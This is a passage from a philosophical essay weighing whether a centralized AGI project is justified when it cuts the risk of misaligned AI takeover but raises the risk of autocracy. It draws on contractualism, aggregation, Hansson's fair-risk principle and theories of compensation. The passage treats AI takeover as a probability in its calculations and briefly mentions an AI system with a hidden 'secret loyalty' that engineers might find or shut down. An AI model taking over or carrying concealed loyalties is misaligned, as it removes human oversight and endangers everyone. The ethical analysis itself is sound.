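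Even this may be too generous to the founders, because it counts only the added risk of autocracy as theirs. They would also be responsible for the 10 percent risk that their own AI takes over. If we count every risk from the project as imposed and every risk from the race as allowed, the project is better only if *k* × 0.175 is less than 0.225, which means *k* must be below about 1.29.

The comparison depends on who founds the project. If the racing companies merge voluntarily, they impose the risks both before and after the merger, so *k* applies to both sides and makes no difference. If a government takes over the companies, it seems to replace a risk it allowed with one it imposes. That distinction is weaker if the government subsidized the companies, bought their products and blocked attempts to regulate them, because it then contributed to the earlier risk. The government's duty to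 protect its citizens, which a bystander doesn't have, weakens the distinction further.

MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that the constraint can be defended in this form. A trip to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, which can change when some of them conceive a child and therefore which child they have. That child will affect many others, and over the centuries the trip may cause and prevent a great many deaths in traffic accidents alone. If the deaths it causes count for more than those it prevents, people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen find this conclusion absurd, and think the most promising way to avoid it is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future.

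The supermarket argument does not by itself justify the founders in setting *k* to 1, because it relies on effects that nobody can foresee, whereas autocracy is a foreseeable danger of the project. A defender of the constraint still has to explain why unforeseeable harms matter less, and MacAskill and Mogensen reject several attempts to do so. But most people are more confident that the driver should not run over the walker than they are in any theory about effects centuries away.

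### When the same people bear both risks

In Foot's case, the driver would kill one person to save others, whereas a surgeon imposes a risk on the same patient who stands to benefit. Suppose an unconscious patient has a 20 percent chance of dying without an operation and a 15 percent chance of dying from it. If deaths on the operating table counted double, the surgeon would have to leave him alone, which is clearly wrong. The patient has not consented, so actual consent can't be what makes the operation permissible. A better explanation is that the surgeon isn't sacrificing one person's safety for another's.

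If so, *k* should be close to 1 whenever each person bears both risks, as everybody would with AGI. MacAskill and Mogensen resist this idea with an example from Frances Kamm. A community is thinking of buying a self-driving ambulance that cannot stop for a pedestrian if it must run that person over to save a greater number of patients on board. All the residents are equally likely to be patients or pedestrians, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong to use it, which suggests that the constraint applies even when an arrangement is in everyone's interest beforehand.

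Some people may not share this intuition. Ordinary ambulances speed through traffic and put pedestrians at risk, and few people object as long as they save many more people than they kill. Kamm's ambulance seems worse because, at the moment of the collision, one person dies for the sake of others.

An AGI project has something in common with both cases. If it led to an autocracy that oppressed everyone about equally, it would be like an operation that went wrong, since it would have harmed the same people the founders had tried to save. If the autocracy persecuted a minority while everyone else was safe from a takeover, the project would be more like the ambulance. It therefore seems reasonable to use a *k* near 1 for most people and a higher one for journalists, dissidents and others an autocrat would likely single out.

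### The lesser evil

Even people who accept the constraint against doing harm usually think that preventing a disaster can override it. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer, in *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, explain that a person has a lesser-evil justification for contravening someone's rights if doing so would prevent enough harm relative to the strength of those rights. In the standard example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most philosophers think the bystander may divert it.

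Philosophers disagree about whether a bystander who has a lesser-evil justification for causing harm must act on it. Helen Frowe thinks the bystander almost always must, while Gordon-Solmon and Pummer defend the more common view that the bystander usually has a choice. If Frowe is right, a government with a good enough case for a centralized project would be wrong to refuse to create one. On the more common view, it could refuse because it did not want to endanger people itself.

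The law recognizes a similar justification. Someone who breaks the law in an emergency, for example by driving with an expired license to help an injured person, can plead that doing so was the lesser evil (Uniacke 2023, *In Defence of Necessity*). In some jurisdictions, this plea is not a defense to murder.

Uniacke argues that *proportionality*, which compares the harm an act would cause with the harm it would prevent, should be kept separate from *necessity*, which compares the act with other ways of achieving the same thing. Thomas Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* makes a parallel point about war, that even one with significant benefits is wrong if diplomacy could have achieved them less destructively. A centralized project might therefore be proportionate, because it was better than the race, and still be wrong because regulation would have been enough.

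The founders could point out that regulation would protect slightly less against takeover, leaving a 12 percent risk in the figures above, against 10 percent with the project. But they would then have to justify the extra protection, which adds nine percentage points to the risk of autocracy. At *d* = 0.5, choosing the project over regulation would reduce the expected loss from takeover by 0.02 and increase the expected loss from autocracy by 0.045. The same reasoning applies to the project's design. If independent inspectors or an expiry date would reduce the danger of autocracy without weakening the protection against takeover, the founders cannot claim that a project without them is necessary.

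It is less obvious whose options count. The executives of an AI company cannot pass laws, so merging with their rivals might be the least harmful thing they could do themselves. *Necessity and Other-Defence* discusses a man standing on a trap door above a crocodile swamp. A villain is about to open the trap door, and the man can stop him only by shooting him dead, but a rescuer is able and willing to stop the villain by breaking his finger. The paper argues that the shooting is unnecessary, and therefore wrong, because the purpose of defensive force is to avert the threat, and it doesn't matter who averts it. By the same reasoning, a merger is unnecessary if a government is able and willing to regulate the companies instead.

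*Necessity and Other-Defence* allows the man on the trap door to shoot if he does not know that anyone is coming, because what he may do depends on what he can reasonably believe. Founders who had good evidence that no government would act could defend their project in the same way, but not if they had lobbied against regulation and then cited its absence. They also have more reason than he does to look for a gentler method, because the people they would endanger, unlike his attacker, have attacked nobody.

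If there is no gentler method, the founders must still show that the harm they would prevent is great enough. The bystander can justify diverting the trolley because one person will die instead of five. The founders would want to make a similar argument from numbers, since they would be protecting some eight billion people.

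## Can the number of people protected justify the risk?

The founders of a centralized AGI project could claim to be protecting a very large number of people, especially if they included future generations. Even if their project led to an autocracy that killed millions, they could say they had acted to prevent a far greater expected number of deaths.

Contractualists and many other philosophers reject this sort of adding up. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) gives a case much like that of Jones in the transmitter room. A bystander can stop a driverless train before it hits an unconscious man on the track, but stopping it will make everyone on board late. Most people think she must stop it, however many passengers there are.

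### Why not add everything up?

One reason is that nobody would experience the total. If ten people have one headache each, nobody suffers as much as a person who has ten headaches. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons. Another reason is that it would be disrespectful to tell the man on the track that his life had been weighed against some missed appointments, because this suggests that one has not understood what he stands to lose.

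Defenders of aggregation reply that societies trade lives for small benefits all the time, which is a version of the problem of paralysis. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* gives the example of trees that governments plant beside highways for their looks, although a driver will probably hit one eventually and die.

A complete ban on adding up different people's losses also gives strange results when the smaller losses are serious. Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, points out that the ban would require us to save one person from death rather than a very large number from paraplegia.

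### Limited aggregation

Many philosophers therefore prefer *limited aggregation*, on which smaller claims may be added together against a larger one only if each is serious enough compared with it. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from the common judgments that we should save many people from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death, but should save one person from death rather than any number of people from a very minor harm. Mann (2026) calls such views a middle ground between accepting and rejecting aggregation.

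Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* sets out Voorhoeve's principle. Everyone with something at stake has a claim to help. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help and the worse off she would be without it. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count.

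To decide whether a claim is strong enough to count against another, Voorhoeve asks what people may refuse to do for one another. In Lazar's illustration, Yolanda would have to put up with a headache if that would save Xavier's life, so her claim to avoid the headache does not count against his claim to live. Neither do the claims of a billion other people with headaches. But she would not have to give up her legs to save him, so the claims of people who would otherwise lose their legs do count, and enough of them could outweigh his.

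The principle has awkward consequences of its own. Suppose we can either save Xavier's life or both save Yolanda from quadriplegia and cure a great many headaches. The principle rules out choosing the second option because of the headaches, even though quadriplegia is almost as bad as death and the headaches might seem to make up the difference. Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which of the other options is right, because it can introduce a stronger claim that stops weaker ones from counting. Lazar revises the principle to avoid some of these results, but concedes that problems remain.

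### Tiny gains for vast populations

Curran mainly argues against longtermism, the view that we often have compelling moral reasons to improve the very distant future because so many people may live in it. She imagines a philanthropist called Arthur who can fund either a medical treatment or AI security research, but not both. The treatment is for ten patients who will almost certainly survive with it and certainly die without it. The research is in a country of 100 million people, each of whom has a one in a million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. It would halve that risk, saving 100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50 lives in expectation, about 40 more than the treatment.

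If Arthur may not add claims together, he must help the patients, since each of them has far more at stake than any citizen. Curran thinks limited aggregation leads to the same answer. To show why, she describes Harry, who sees a child choking across a road. Drivers cannot see far along it, so crossing would carry a very small risk of being killed. Most people think he has to cross. If so, a claim to avoid a tiny risk of death does not count against a claim to avoid near-certain death, just as a headache does not count against a life.

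Lazar would disagree. In one of his examples, Xavier faces a 1 in 2 chance of death, and each member of a large group faces a 1 in 10 million chance. Lazar thinks we should help the group if it has more than 5 million members, because the harm is the same for everyone and the expected number of deaths is higher in the group. Harry's case shows only that one person should accept a tiny risk to save one child. It is less obvious that 100 million people must each accept such a risk to save ten patients, if about 50 of the 100 million would die as a result.

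The dispute matters to any argument for an AGI project that relies on future generations. Curran cites an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that at least 100 trillion people are still to come, in expectation. If a project reduced the risk of extinction by one in a million, it would protect 100 million future lives in expectation. Suppose it also made autocracy ten percentage points more likely, and the autocracy would kill 80 million people. That would add 8 million expected deaths. Someone who only added up lives would approve of the project, even though it barely reduced the risk of takeover and greatly increased the risk of dictatorship for everyone alive.

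Curran's objection blocks this argument even if future people have the same kind of claims as living people, because each future person would gain one chance in a million, while each living person would face a rise of ten percentage points in the risk of autocracy. Curran assumes for the sake of argument that future people have such claims, but whether people who might never exist can have them at all is a further question.

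The founders could not answer Curran by pointing out that the risk of takeover was already high. She explains that the claims are weak because the action changes the risk so little, not because the risk was small to begin with. She does allow that people who face a high risk may deserve some extra weight because they are badly off in expectation.

Her objection would apply much less strongly to a project that reduced living people's risk by several percentage points. On the basic figures, centralizing reduces each person's risk of takeover from 20 to 10 percent. If Harry had a one in ten chance of being killed on the road, few people would say that he had to cross, so a claim to avoid a risk of that size does count against a claim to avoid death. It is less clear whether a reduction of one percentage point would count. Nobody has established exactly how large the risk must be, but the threshold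 lies between one in a million and one in ten.

The same objection might seem to apply to people who make small contributions. An engineer at the project might reduce the risk of takeover by only one in a million, and Curran's argument may imply that she should instead spend her time helping someone in urgent need. Curran discusses a similar problem in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. A volcano has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing all 10 million residents of a city. A government can either remove the danger or pay to treat one dying patient, Donald. It seems absurd that the government must choose Donald, and Curran admits that this conclusion is hard for contractualists to accept.

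She replies that we should judge a whole program of disaster prevention, since protecting many cities from many hazards will almost certainly save someone eventually. The engineer could likewise say that she is part of an effort that reduces the risk by ten percentage points. This reply helps the founders less, because AGI is not one of a long series of similar hazards.

### When a harm strikes everyone together

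Suppose a million people each face a 0.1 percent risk of death. If the risks are independent, about 1,000 people will die, and the chance that nobody dies is negligible. This is how the vaccine in Frick's example works. If instead the risk comes from a single event that would kill them all, there is a 99.9 percent chance that nobody dies and a 0.1 percent chance that a million people do. In both cases, the expected number of deaths is 1,000 and each person's risk is 0.1 percent.

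Steuwer extends his Californian examples to show how this difference affects complaints. In each case, 40 million people have a one in 40 million chance of death. If a roulette wheel picks one victim, somebody is sure to die. If a separate randomly triggered gun is aimed at each person, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will die and a 26 percent chance that at least two will. If a gas will either kill the whole state or do nothing, there is only a one in 40 million chance that anybody will die.

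The *ex ante* complaint is the same in all three cases, because no particular Californian's prospects change. The *ex post* complaint, that of whoever ends up worst off, falls from certain death with the wheel to a one in 40 million chance of death with the gas. The two standpoints coincide with the gas because everyone will share the same fate, so no one's risk is greater than anyone else's.

A misaligned takeover that killed everyone would be like the gas. On the basic figures, there is an 80 percent chance of no takeover even if the companies kept racing, so the founders could not say that somebody was bound to die without their project, as a doctor might say about an untreated epidemic.

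Curran thinks this weakens the case for preventing shared disasters. If Arthur pays for the AI research, he cannot tell the ten patients that he expected 50 other people to die without it, because he was almost certain that none would. In her view, an expected number of deaths matters only to the extent that it reflects what we can reasonably expect to happen.

Applied strictly, that standard would count against the founders even if the project cut the risk of a takeover by ten percentage points, since there would still be a 90 percent chance that it made no difference to whether one occurred. But there would also be a 90 percent chance that the project made no difference to whether an autocracy arose. A critic who dismissed the change in takeover risk as too unlikely to matter would also have to dismiss the change in the risk of autocracy.

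Unlike the gas, an autocracy would affect people unequally, killing some and making others rich. The *ex ante* and *ex post* standpoints therefore lead to the same assessment of the danger the project reduces but different assessments of the danger it adds.

### Equal risks and catastrophes

People often want to share risks equally and to avoid disasters that kill many people at once. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that these two aims conflict when individual risks are independent. The conflict arises even with only two people. In each row below, the expected number of deaths is one.

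| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person is certain to die and the other is safe | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each has an independent 50% risk | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| A coin decides which one dies | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A coin decides whether both die | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Someone who wants equal risks will prefer the second row to the first. But equalizing the risks creates a 25 percent chance that both people die, so anyone who is especially anxious to avoid the larger disaster will prefer the first row. Let *u*(*n*) be the value of an outcome in which *n* people die. Preferring the second row means that

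0.25*u*(0) + 0.5*u*(1) + 0.25*u*(2) > *u*(1),

which is the same as *u*(0) + *u*(2) > 2*u*(1). A person with these values would rather gamble between no deaths and two than accept one death for certain. Keeney showed that any preference for equal risks of this kind implies a willingness to gamble with the number of deaths.

The last two rows show why independence matters. In both, the two people face an equal 50 percent risk of death, but one row rules out both dying and the other makes it as likely as possible. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, say that Keeney's assumption of independence limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes. They extend his result to correlated risks.

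It is uncertain whether people give catastrophes extra weight. The philosopher Stefansson observes that a regional governor used the word "catastrophe" for the Kaprun train accident in Austria, which killed 155 people, whereas few would use it for the 552 deaths on the country's roads in a single year. When Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked people to compare the certain loss of one unidentified life with independent risks to everyone, a majority preferred the certain loss, which fits an aversion to catastrophes. But Rheinberger and Treich reviewed the research in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017) and found more evidence against such an aversion than for it.

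A takeover that killed everyone would resemble the last row, because everyone would face the same risk and all would die together. An autocracy would probably kill fewer people but spread the danger less evenly. People who most want to avoid the largest disasters therefore have an extra reason to favor the project, while those who care most about equal risks have an extra reason to oppose it. Comparing only expected deaths would leave out both concerns.

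### An example with expected deaths

Suppose a takeover would kill all 8 billion people alive, and an autocracy would kill 1 percent of them, or 80 million. Suppose also that the project reduces the chance of takeover by only five percentage points, less than in the basic figures.

| | Several unregulated projects | One centralized project | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of takeover | 20% | 15% | −5 points |
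| Chance of autocracy | 5% | 15% | +10 points |
| Expected deaths from takeover | 1.6 billion | 1.2 billion | −400 million |
| Expected deaths from autocracy | 4 million | 12 million | +8 million |
| Chance that either disaster kills anyone | 25% | 30% | +5 points |

The project prevents 50 expected deaths for each one it adds. If nobody can tell whom an autocrat would target, it also reduces each person's risk of being killed from 20.05 to 15.15 percent. If only deaths mattered, both a utilitarian and an *ex ante* contractualist would approve.

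A simple *ex post* rule that forbids aggregation gives the opposite answer. Under this rule, we take each disaster in turn, find the person who would lose the most in it, and multiply that loss by the change in the disaster's probability. The rule rejects the project because someone the autocrat would kill has a complaint against it equal to ten percentage points of risk of death, while someone a takeover would kill has a complaint against the race equal to only five.

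The rule would give the same result if the autocrat killed only one person, because it depends on how likely it is that somebody will die in each way, not on how many people would die. It would therefore rank a ten-point risk of losing every human being as better than an eleven-point risk of losing one.

### Does this discredit the rule?

Steuwer thinks that such a rule cannot handle harms that strike everyone together. In *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, he considers an unlikely disaster that would severely harm everyone in a group if it happened, and no one otherwise. If we consider only the worst-off person's claim, we must discount it heavily because the disaster is unlikely. The claim might then be too weak to count against curing sore throats, and it would stay that weak even if the disaster would strike millions more people, each of whom would also have a serious complaint.

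He also criticizes comparing the strongest complaint in one possible outcome with the strongest in another, as the rule does here. Although comparing people one at a time can be a way of respecting each of them, he argues that doing the same with outcomes lets a single possibility decide everything.

The verdict also depends on how we pick out the victims. In his earlier paper, Steuwer considers whoever would be worst off in each outcome, then whoever would be second worst off, and so on. Whoever fills the 80 million worst-off places dies in either disaster, so the project raises their risk from 25 to 30 percent. Whoever fills the other 7.92 billion places dies only in a takeover, so the project lowers their risk from 20 to 15 percent. On this approach, the strongest opposing complaints are equal, at five percentage points each. A contractualist who uses numbers to break ties would choose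 the project.

Limited aggregation handles the example more easily. Nobody would have to accept a five percent risk of death to spare a stranger a ten percent risk, so the smaller claims count. Adding up the claims on each side gives 400 million expected deaths against 8 million.

It is harder to state a version of limited aggregation that works for every risky choice. Steuwer tests several with the case of Anne, who is trapped in a mine. Her rescuers could instead spend the money for her rescue on curing a very large number of sore throats. They are almost sure she is alive, but there is a slight chance she has just died. If we compare claims only within each possible outcome, the sore throats count in the outcome where she is dead, because no more serious claim competes with them there. With enough sore throats, we would have to abandon her because of the slight chance that she is dead.

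Comparing claims across all the outcomes creates the opposite problem. Suppose Anne is almost certainly dead, and the money could relieve moderate chronic pain for many people. Her claim would prevent theirs from counting, however slim the hope of saving her. Discounting each claim by its probability before comparing them may help here, but it makes the strength of a claim depend on whether we know who might be saved. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that one of 10,000 people on a sinking ship is still alive, and nobody knows which one. Each has a one in 20,000 chance of being the survivor, so each claim might be too weak to count even against a small benefit to others, whereas a single named passenger with a 50 percent chance of survival would have a strong claim.

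Steuwer concludes that these failures strengthen the case for judging risks *ex ante*, but Lazar finds that approach just as unsatisfactory on its own. Imagine two terrorist attacks that would each kill 100 people on average, one in an airport lounge and the other in a subway station. More people pass through the station, so each faces a lower risk, but that hardly seems to matter. Lazar suggests asking how much risk one person could be required to bear to prevent the expected harm to everyone else. If accepting a ten-percentage-point increase in one's risk of death would prevent 400 million expected deaths, it is hard to believe that refusing would be permissible.

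*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska 2025) gives the rule some support. Suppose you must either shoot at someone with a revolver that has one of its six chambers loaded, or destroy an opaque box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Zameska thinks contractualists must destroy the box. The person in front of the revolver certainly exists and is owed a justification. If you fired and the box turned out to be empty, you would have endangered a real person for the sake of nobody. *Ex post* contractualists therefore cannot treat two options as equal just because the expected losses are equal, and the founders cannot refute the rule just by citing expected deaths.

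If the box had a one in six chance of containing 100 people, Zameska's defense would seem to require destroying it to spare one person from the revolver. Zameska accepts that this looks extremely implausible, but attributes it to contractualism's general prohibition on aggregation. Readers who cannot accept the result may take it as an argument against contractualism itself.

The example with 8 billion people gives them an even stronger reason to do so. A rule that cannot distinguish the death of one person from the death of everyone should not alone settle a choice between them. The autocrat's victims still have a real complaint under that rule, but it must be weighed against the complaints of everyone whom a takeover would kill.

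Zameska's distinction does not help either side much here, because both the people the founders want to protect and the people an autocrat would threaten are already alive. The distinction would weaken an argument that relied on future generations, since nobody knows whether those people will exist.

### Eight billion people on both sides

The comparison of 400 million deaths with 8 million leaves out the harm to the survivors under autocracy, about 7.9 billion people who would live under rulers they could never remove. Limited aggregation lets us count that loss, because few people think anyone must accept a lifetime of dictatorship to save one stranger's life.

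If a death counts as a loss of 1, the five-point fall in takeover risk prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 8 billion, or 400 million. The ten-point rise in autocracy risk adds an expected loss of 0.10 × 8 billion × *d*, or 800 million × *d*, where *d* is now the average badness of autocracy across the whole population. The two are equal when *d* is 0.5. If survivors would find autocracy at least half as bad as death, the project does more harm than good, although it reduces expected deaths by 392 million.

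A centralized AGI project endangers the same 8 billion people it is meant to protect, so the size of the population cancels out when the project's risk is compared with the danger it would prevent. In the trolley case, by contrast, the people endangered are not the people saved. The number of people protected strengthens the founders' case only to the extent that most people would escape serious loss under autocracy.

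Aggregation does help the founders in one respect. It would require only the average *d* to be below the limit, whereas Frick's *ex ante* test requires every individual's *d* to be below it. The founders could therefore go ahead despite objections from a minority who feared autocracy far more than takeover.

Limited aggregation may not allow even that. In this example, someone whose *d* is 0.3 gains the equivalent of a two-point reduction in her risk of death, while someone whose *d* is 4 bears the equivalent of a 35-point increase in his. If she would be required to accept a 2 percent risk of death to spare him that much greater danger, her claim does not count against his, and neither do the claims of billions of people like her.

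## Who bears the added risk, and could they be compensated?

Because an autocracy would harm some people far more than others, a project can make the average person safer and still put a particular group in more danger. In the example with expected deaths, the project reduced the chance of takeover from 20 to 15 percent but increased the chance of autocracy from 5 to 15 percent, and the autocrat killed 80 million people. Suppose all his victims came from a group of about 133 million people whom he regarded as enemies. Each member would have a 60 percent chance of dying if he took power. The lower chance of takeover reduces a member's risk of death by five percentage points, but the higher chance of autocracy adds 0.6 × 10, or six points, so the total rises from 23 to 24 percent. For everyone outside the group, the risk falls from 20 to 15 percent. The project still prevents 392 million expected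 deaths, the same number as if the autocrat chose his victims at random.

On these figures, the project raises the risk of death for anyone whose chance of dying under autocracy is above 50 percent. That threshold is the fall in takeover risk divided by the rise in autocracy risk. Few groups would face a risk that high, but this calculation leaves out prison, torture and fear. If surviving under the autocracy were 0.3 times as bad as death, the project would be against the interests of anyone whose chance of dying under it was above about 29 percent.

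The table below applies the same probabilities to four people. The values of *d*, the badness of autocracy relative to a takeover, are invented. A negative *d* means the person would be better off under autocracy than if neither disaster happened.

| | *d* | Expected loss, several projects | Expected loss, one project | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who would help to rule | −0.5 | 0.175 | 0.075 | −0.100 |
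| A citizen the autocrat leaves alone | 0.3 | 0.215 | 0.195 | −0.020 |
| A person abroad whom he exploits | 0.6 | 0.230 | 0.240 | +0.010 |
| A member of the targeted group | 0.72 | 0.236 | 0.258 | +0.022 |

People abroad might fare worse than citizens because a ruler who began as a president or a company executive would have most of his friends, relatives and supporters at home. Colonial governments often did things to their subjects overseas that they would not have dared to do to their own voters.

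Nobody can say exactly whom an unknown autocrat would persecute. Besides obvious targets such as journalists and minorities, the victims might include people who feel safe today, such as engineers who know how to find a secret loyalty in an AI system or shut the system down.

### Hansson's fair system of risks

Hansson uses a gas leak in a chemical factory to show why it matters who bears a risk. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbors a 0.1 percent chance of death. Releasing the gas leads to more expected deaths, 10 rather than 0.9, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might still choose it because it could be unfair to send one man to an almost certain death.

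Many people would disagree, since about ten neighbors would die. The targeted group also has a weaker complaint than the repairman, at least about deaths, because each member's risk rises by one percentage point rather than 90. But the example makes it plausible that the founders owe the group an explanation that mentions more than the total.

Hansson develops his principle by correcting simpler ones. In ordinary risk analysis, a risk is acceptable if its total benefits outweigh its total harms. By that standard, a Swedish factory could pollute its surroundings for the good of the national economy, even though its neighbors would bear the whole health risk and get little of the money. Requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed to it would prevent this, but it would bring back the problem of paralysis.

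Letting motorists exchange risks solves that problem for traffic, but it leaves out a woman who lives beside a factory and never buys its product, while people in another town breathe the fumes from making the things she does buy. Exchanges like hers can run through long chains of strangers, so Hansson considers whether the whole system works to each person's advantage.

Even a system that passes this test may be unjust. Hansson imagines a society with a protected upper class and a lower class that does all the dangerous work. The workers are slightly better off than they would be outside society, so the system passes. He concludes that people exposed to a risk are also entitled to a fair share of the advantages. In his final version, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to that person's advantage. Anyone who wants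 to impose a risk must then justify exposing each particular person, which is harder than showing that the risk is worth taking overall.

In the table, the AGI project fails this test for the targeted group and the person abroad because it makes both worse off. The founders might answer that the system also includes AGI's benefits, such as new medicines. But if regulated companies could also provide those benefits, the group gains nothing from centralization in return for the extra danger.

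Better safeguards could make the project advantageous to everyone, but it could still resemble the two-class society. In the table, the future ruler gains five times as much from the project as the ordinary citizen does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson's later work adds that a fair system may also have to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability. People can't help belonging to a persecuted minority, just as they can't help being ill, so a fair project would presumably have to do something similar for them.

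The current race to build AGI would hardly pass the test either. Shareholders and employees collect the profits, while everyone else shares the danger. But a government can still use Hansson's principle to identify who a proposed project would treat unfairly.

### Decision-makers who gain from the harm

The owner of the polluting factory makes money from what it produces, not from his neighbors' illnesses, so he would have no reason to refuse a free filter. But a person who expects to rule under an autocracy would gain from the very outcome that other people fear, so accepting even a free safeguard would mean giving up a chance at that gain.

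We can calculate the size of this conflict of interest from the table. The would-be ruler has a *d* of −0.5, so a ten-point cut in the chance of autocracy is a loss of 0.05 for him, as bad as a five-point rise in the chance of a takeover that would kill him. If he looked only to his own interests, he would rather accept a considerable extra risk of extinction than effective limits on the project's power.

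Most founders probably don't want to be dictators, but they may believe that they or their colleagues would rule well, and so underestimate how bad autocracy would be for people they will never meet. They could correct for this by applying Hansson's principle, which would require them to make their case from the standpoint of a dissident or a person abroad, using that person's *d* instead of their own. A country could also forbid anyone who votes to create the project from later holding office in it.

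The conflict of interest also affects who should pay if things go wrong. Some legal theorists think that people owe compensation when they impose a risk on others who impose no comparable risk on them. Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, argues that two other considerations override this one: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Both count against the founders, who would get the largest benefits and could decline to start the project, whereas a farmer on another continent could do nothing to avoid the risk.

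People other than the founders would also benefit. Cai (2022), in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, observes that a society creates many risks through its choice of institutions, although discussions of social insurance usually treat risks as given and ask whether the state should help people cope with them. Cai argues that a society may create these risks only if its members share them fairly, which means that everyone who benefits from a risk should help compensate the victims, for example through social insurance.

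If the project worked as intended, nearly everyone would benefit. About 7.87 billion people outside the targeted group would each have a risk of death five percentage points lower, preventing 393 million expected deaths. Within the group, the extra percentage point of risk would cause 1.3 million expected deaths. The winners would therefore gain about 300 times as much as the losers lost, and on Cai's principle they ought to use some of that gain to fully compensate the group. If full compensation were possible, the project might leave nobody worse off.

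### What full compensation requires

Robert Nozick gave the standard definition of full compensation in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A payment fully compensates someone for an action if it leaves her no worse off than she would have been without the action or the payment. A driver who dents a parked car can fully compensate the owner by paying for the repair and a few taxi rides.

Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity must compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. The law may stop an epileptic from driving, although he might never have hurt anyone, but the people this makes safer should help pay for his transport. Nozick used this principle to explain how a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. A dominant protection agency could stop independent people from enforcing justice by unreliable methods, as long as it compensated them for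 what they lost, perhaps by protecting them itself.

A centralized AGI project would resemble Nozick's agency in holding a monopoly and justifying it on the grounds that its competitors' methods were dangerous. Under Nozick's principle, it might owe compensation, such as access to its models, to the companies it shut out. But the principle does not require compensation for people whom the monopoly itself endangers. The analogy may not help the project's founders much, since Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's reasoning fails at every step.

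If an autocracy harmed the people the project had endangered, they would have a claim to compensation, even if the founders had been right to choose the project as the lesser evil. McCarthy similarly holds that someone who takes a stranger's drug to save a life still has to pay for it.

Rahul Kumar goes further and makes compensation part of what justifies a risk. In his example, ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one in a million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris, so about ten will be injured. One of them, an Amish farmer named Jeb, loses an arm while tilling his field. Kumar believes society can justify air travel even to Jeb, provided airlines have to take proper care and anyone the debris injures has a claim to compensation.

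### Fifty cents for an arm

Kumar is an *ex ante* contractualist, so he judges a risk by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Richard Endörfer argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) that this view cannot support Kumar's demand for compensation.

Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the loss of an arm. Airlines could promise that sum to each victim. Or they could pay every person under the flight paths 50 cents ($500,000 times the one in a million chance of injury) and give the victims nothing more. Either scheme would cost about $5 million and be worth 50 cents to each person in advance. A person who cared only about expected value would have no reason to prefer the promise, and would choose the advance payment if the airlines raised it to a dollar. *Ex ante* contractualists would then have to tell Jeb, as he lay in his field without an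 arm, that he had already received everything he was owed, which Endörfer calls callous.

*Ex ante* contractualists might reply that people have a duty to help anyone in Jeb's condition, whatever he received beforehand. Endörfer says this leaves them with a dilemma. If the duty covers only first aid and a ride to the hospital, it is still callous to leave Jeb without a prosthesis or an income when others could easily provide both. If the duty is to provide help worth $500,000, then *ex post* contractualists, who judge a risk by the harms people will foreseeably suffer, can rely on it too. They could then permit air travel, and *ex ante* contractualists would lose their main advantage over a rival view that seemed to forbid ordinary life. But in this second case the two views would only agree about air travel, which does not show that *ex ante* contractualists must treat Jeb badly.

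Another reply is that people would be afraid of ending up injured and unpaid. Endörfer thinks that a one in a million risk frightens hardly anyone, and that a slightly larger payment would make up for the fear. Others point out that most people are cautious and would rather have insurance than 50 cents. He again answers that even a cautious person would take the cash if the payment were large enough, perhaps $10,000. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, 20,000 times as much as paying the victims, which seems a good reason to pay the victims instead. Endörfer responds that contractualism does not allow adding up the cost to different people, and that each passenger's share might be small.

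Another option is to give everyone 50 cents and each victim $500,000. But then the airlines could offer a dollar in advance to anyone willing to give up the claim to $500,000, and the problem would return.

Insurance may be a better reply. At a fair price, Jeb's 50 cents would buy $500,000 of cover. People paid in advance could then choose between the cash and the protection, and it would be less obvious that anyone had wronged a man who kept the cash. This works for aviation because a few accidents do not bankrupt insurers or close the courts. After a misaligned takeover or under a permanent autocracy, no insurer would be in a position to pay.

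Endörfer prefers the *ex post* view, on which a guarantee of full compensation can make a risky practice acceptable. He recognizes, however, that the people who have to pay can reasonably object if the compensation costs too much. Nobody can compensate the dead, so where deaths are practically certain he would usually forbid the activity, unless forbidding it would lead to more deaths. On the present figures, forbidding the project would lead to more expected deaths than allowing it.

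He also thinks some conduct is wrong no matter how much the wrongdoer pays for it. Suppose a man aims a six-chambered gun loaded with five bullets at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger and then pays for all the damage. Anyone could reject a principle that permitted this because, apart from the injury, it would be unfair or would threaten people's autonomy. If an AGI project led to permanent rule without consent, the people ruled could object for the same reason, even if the ruler made them rich.

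### Harms for which nobody could pay

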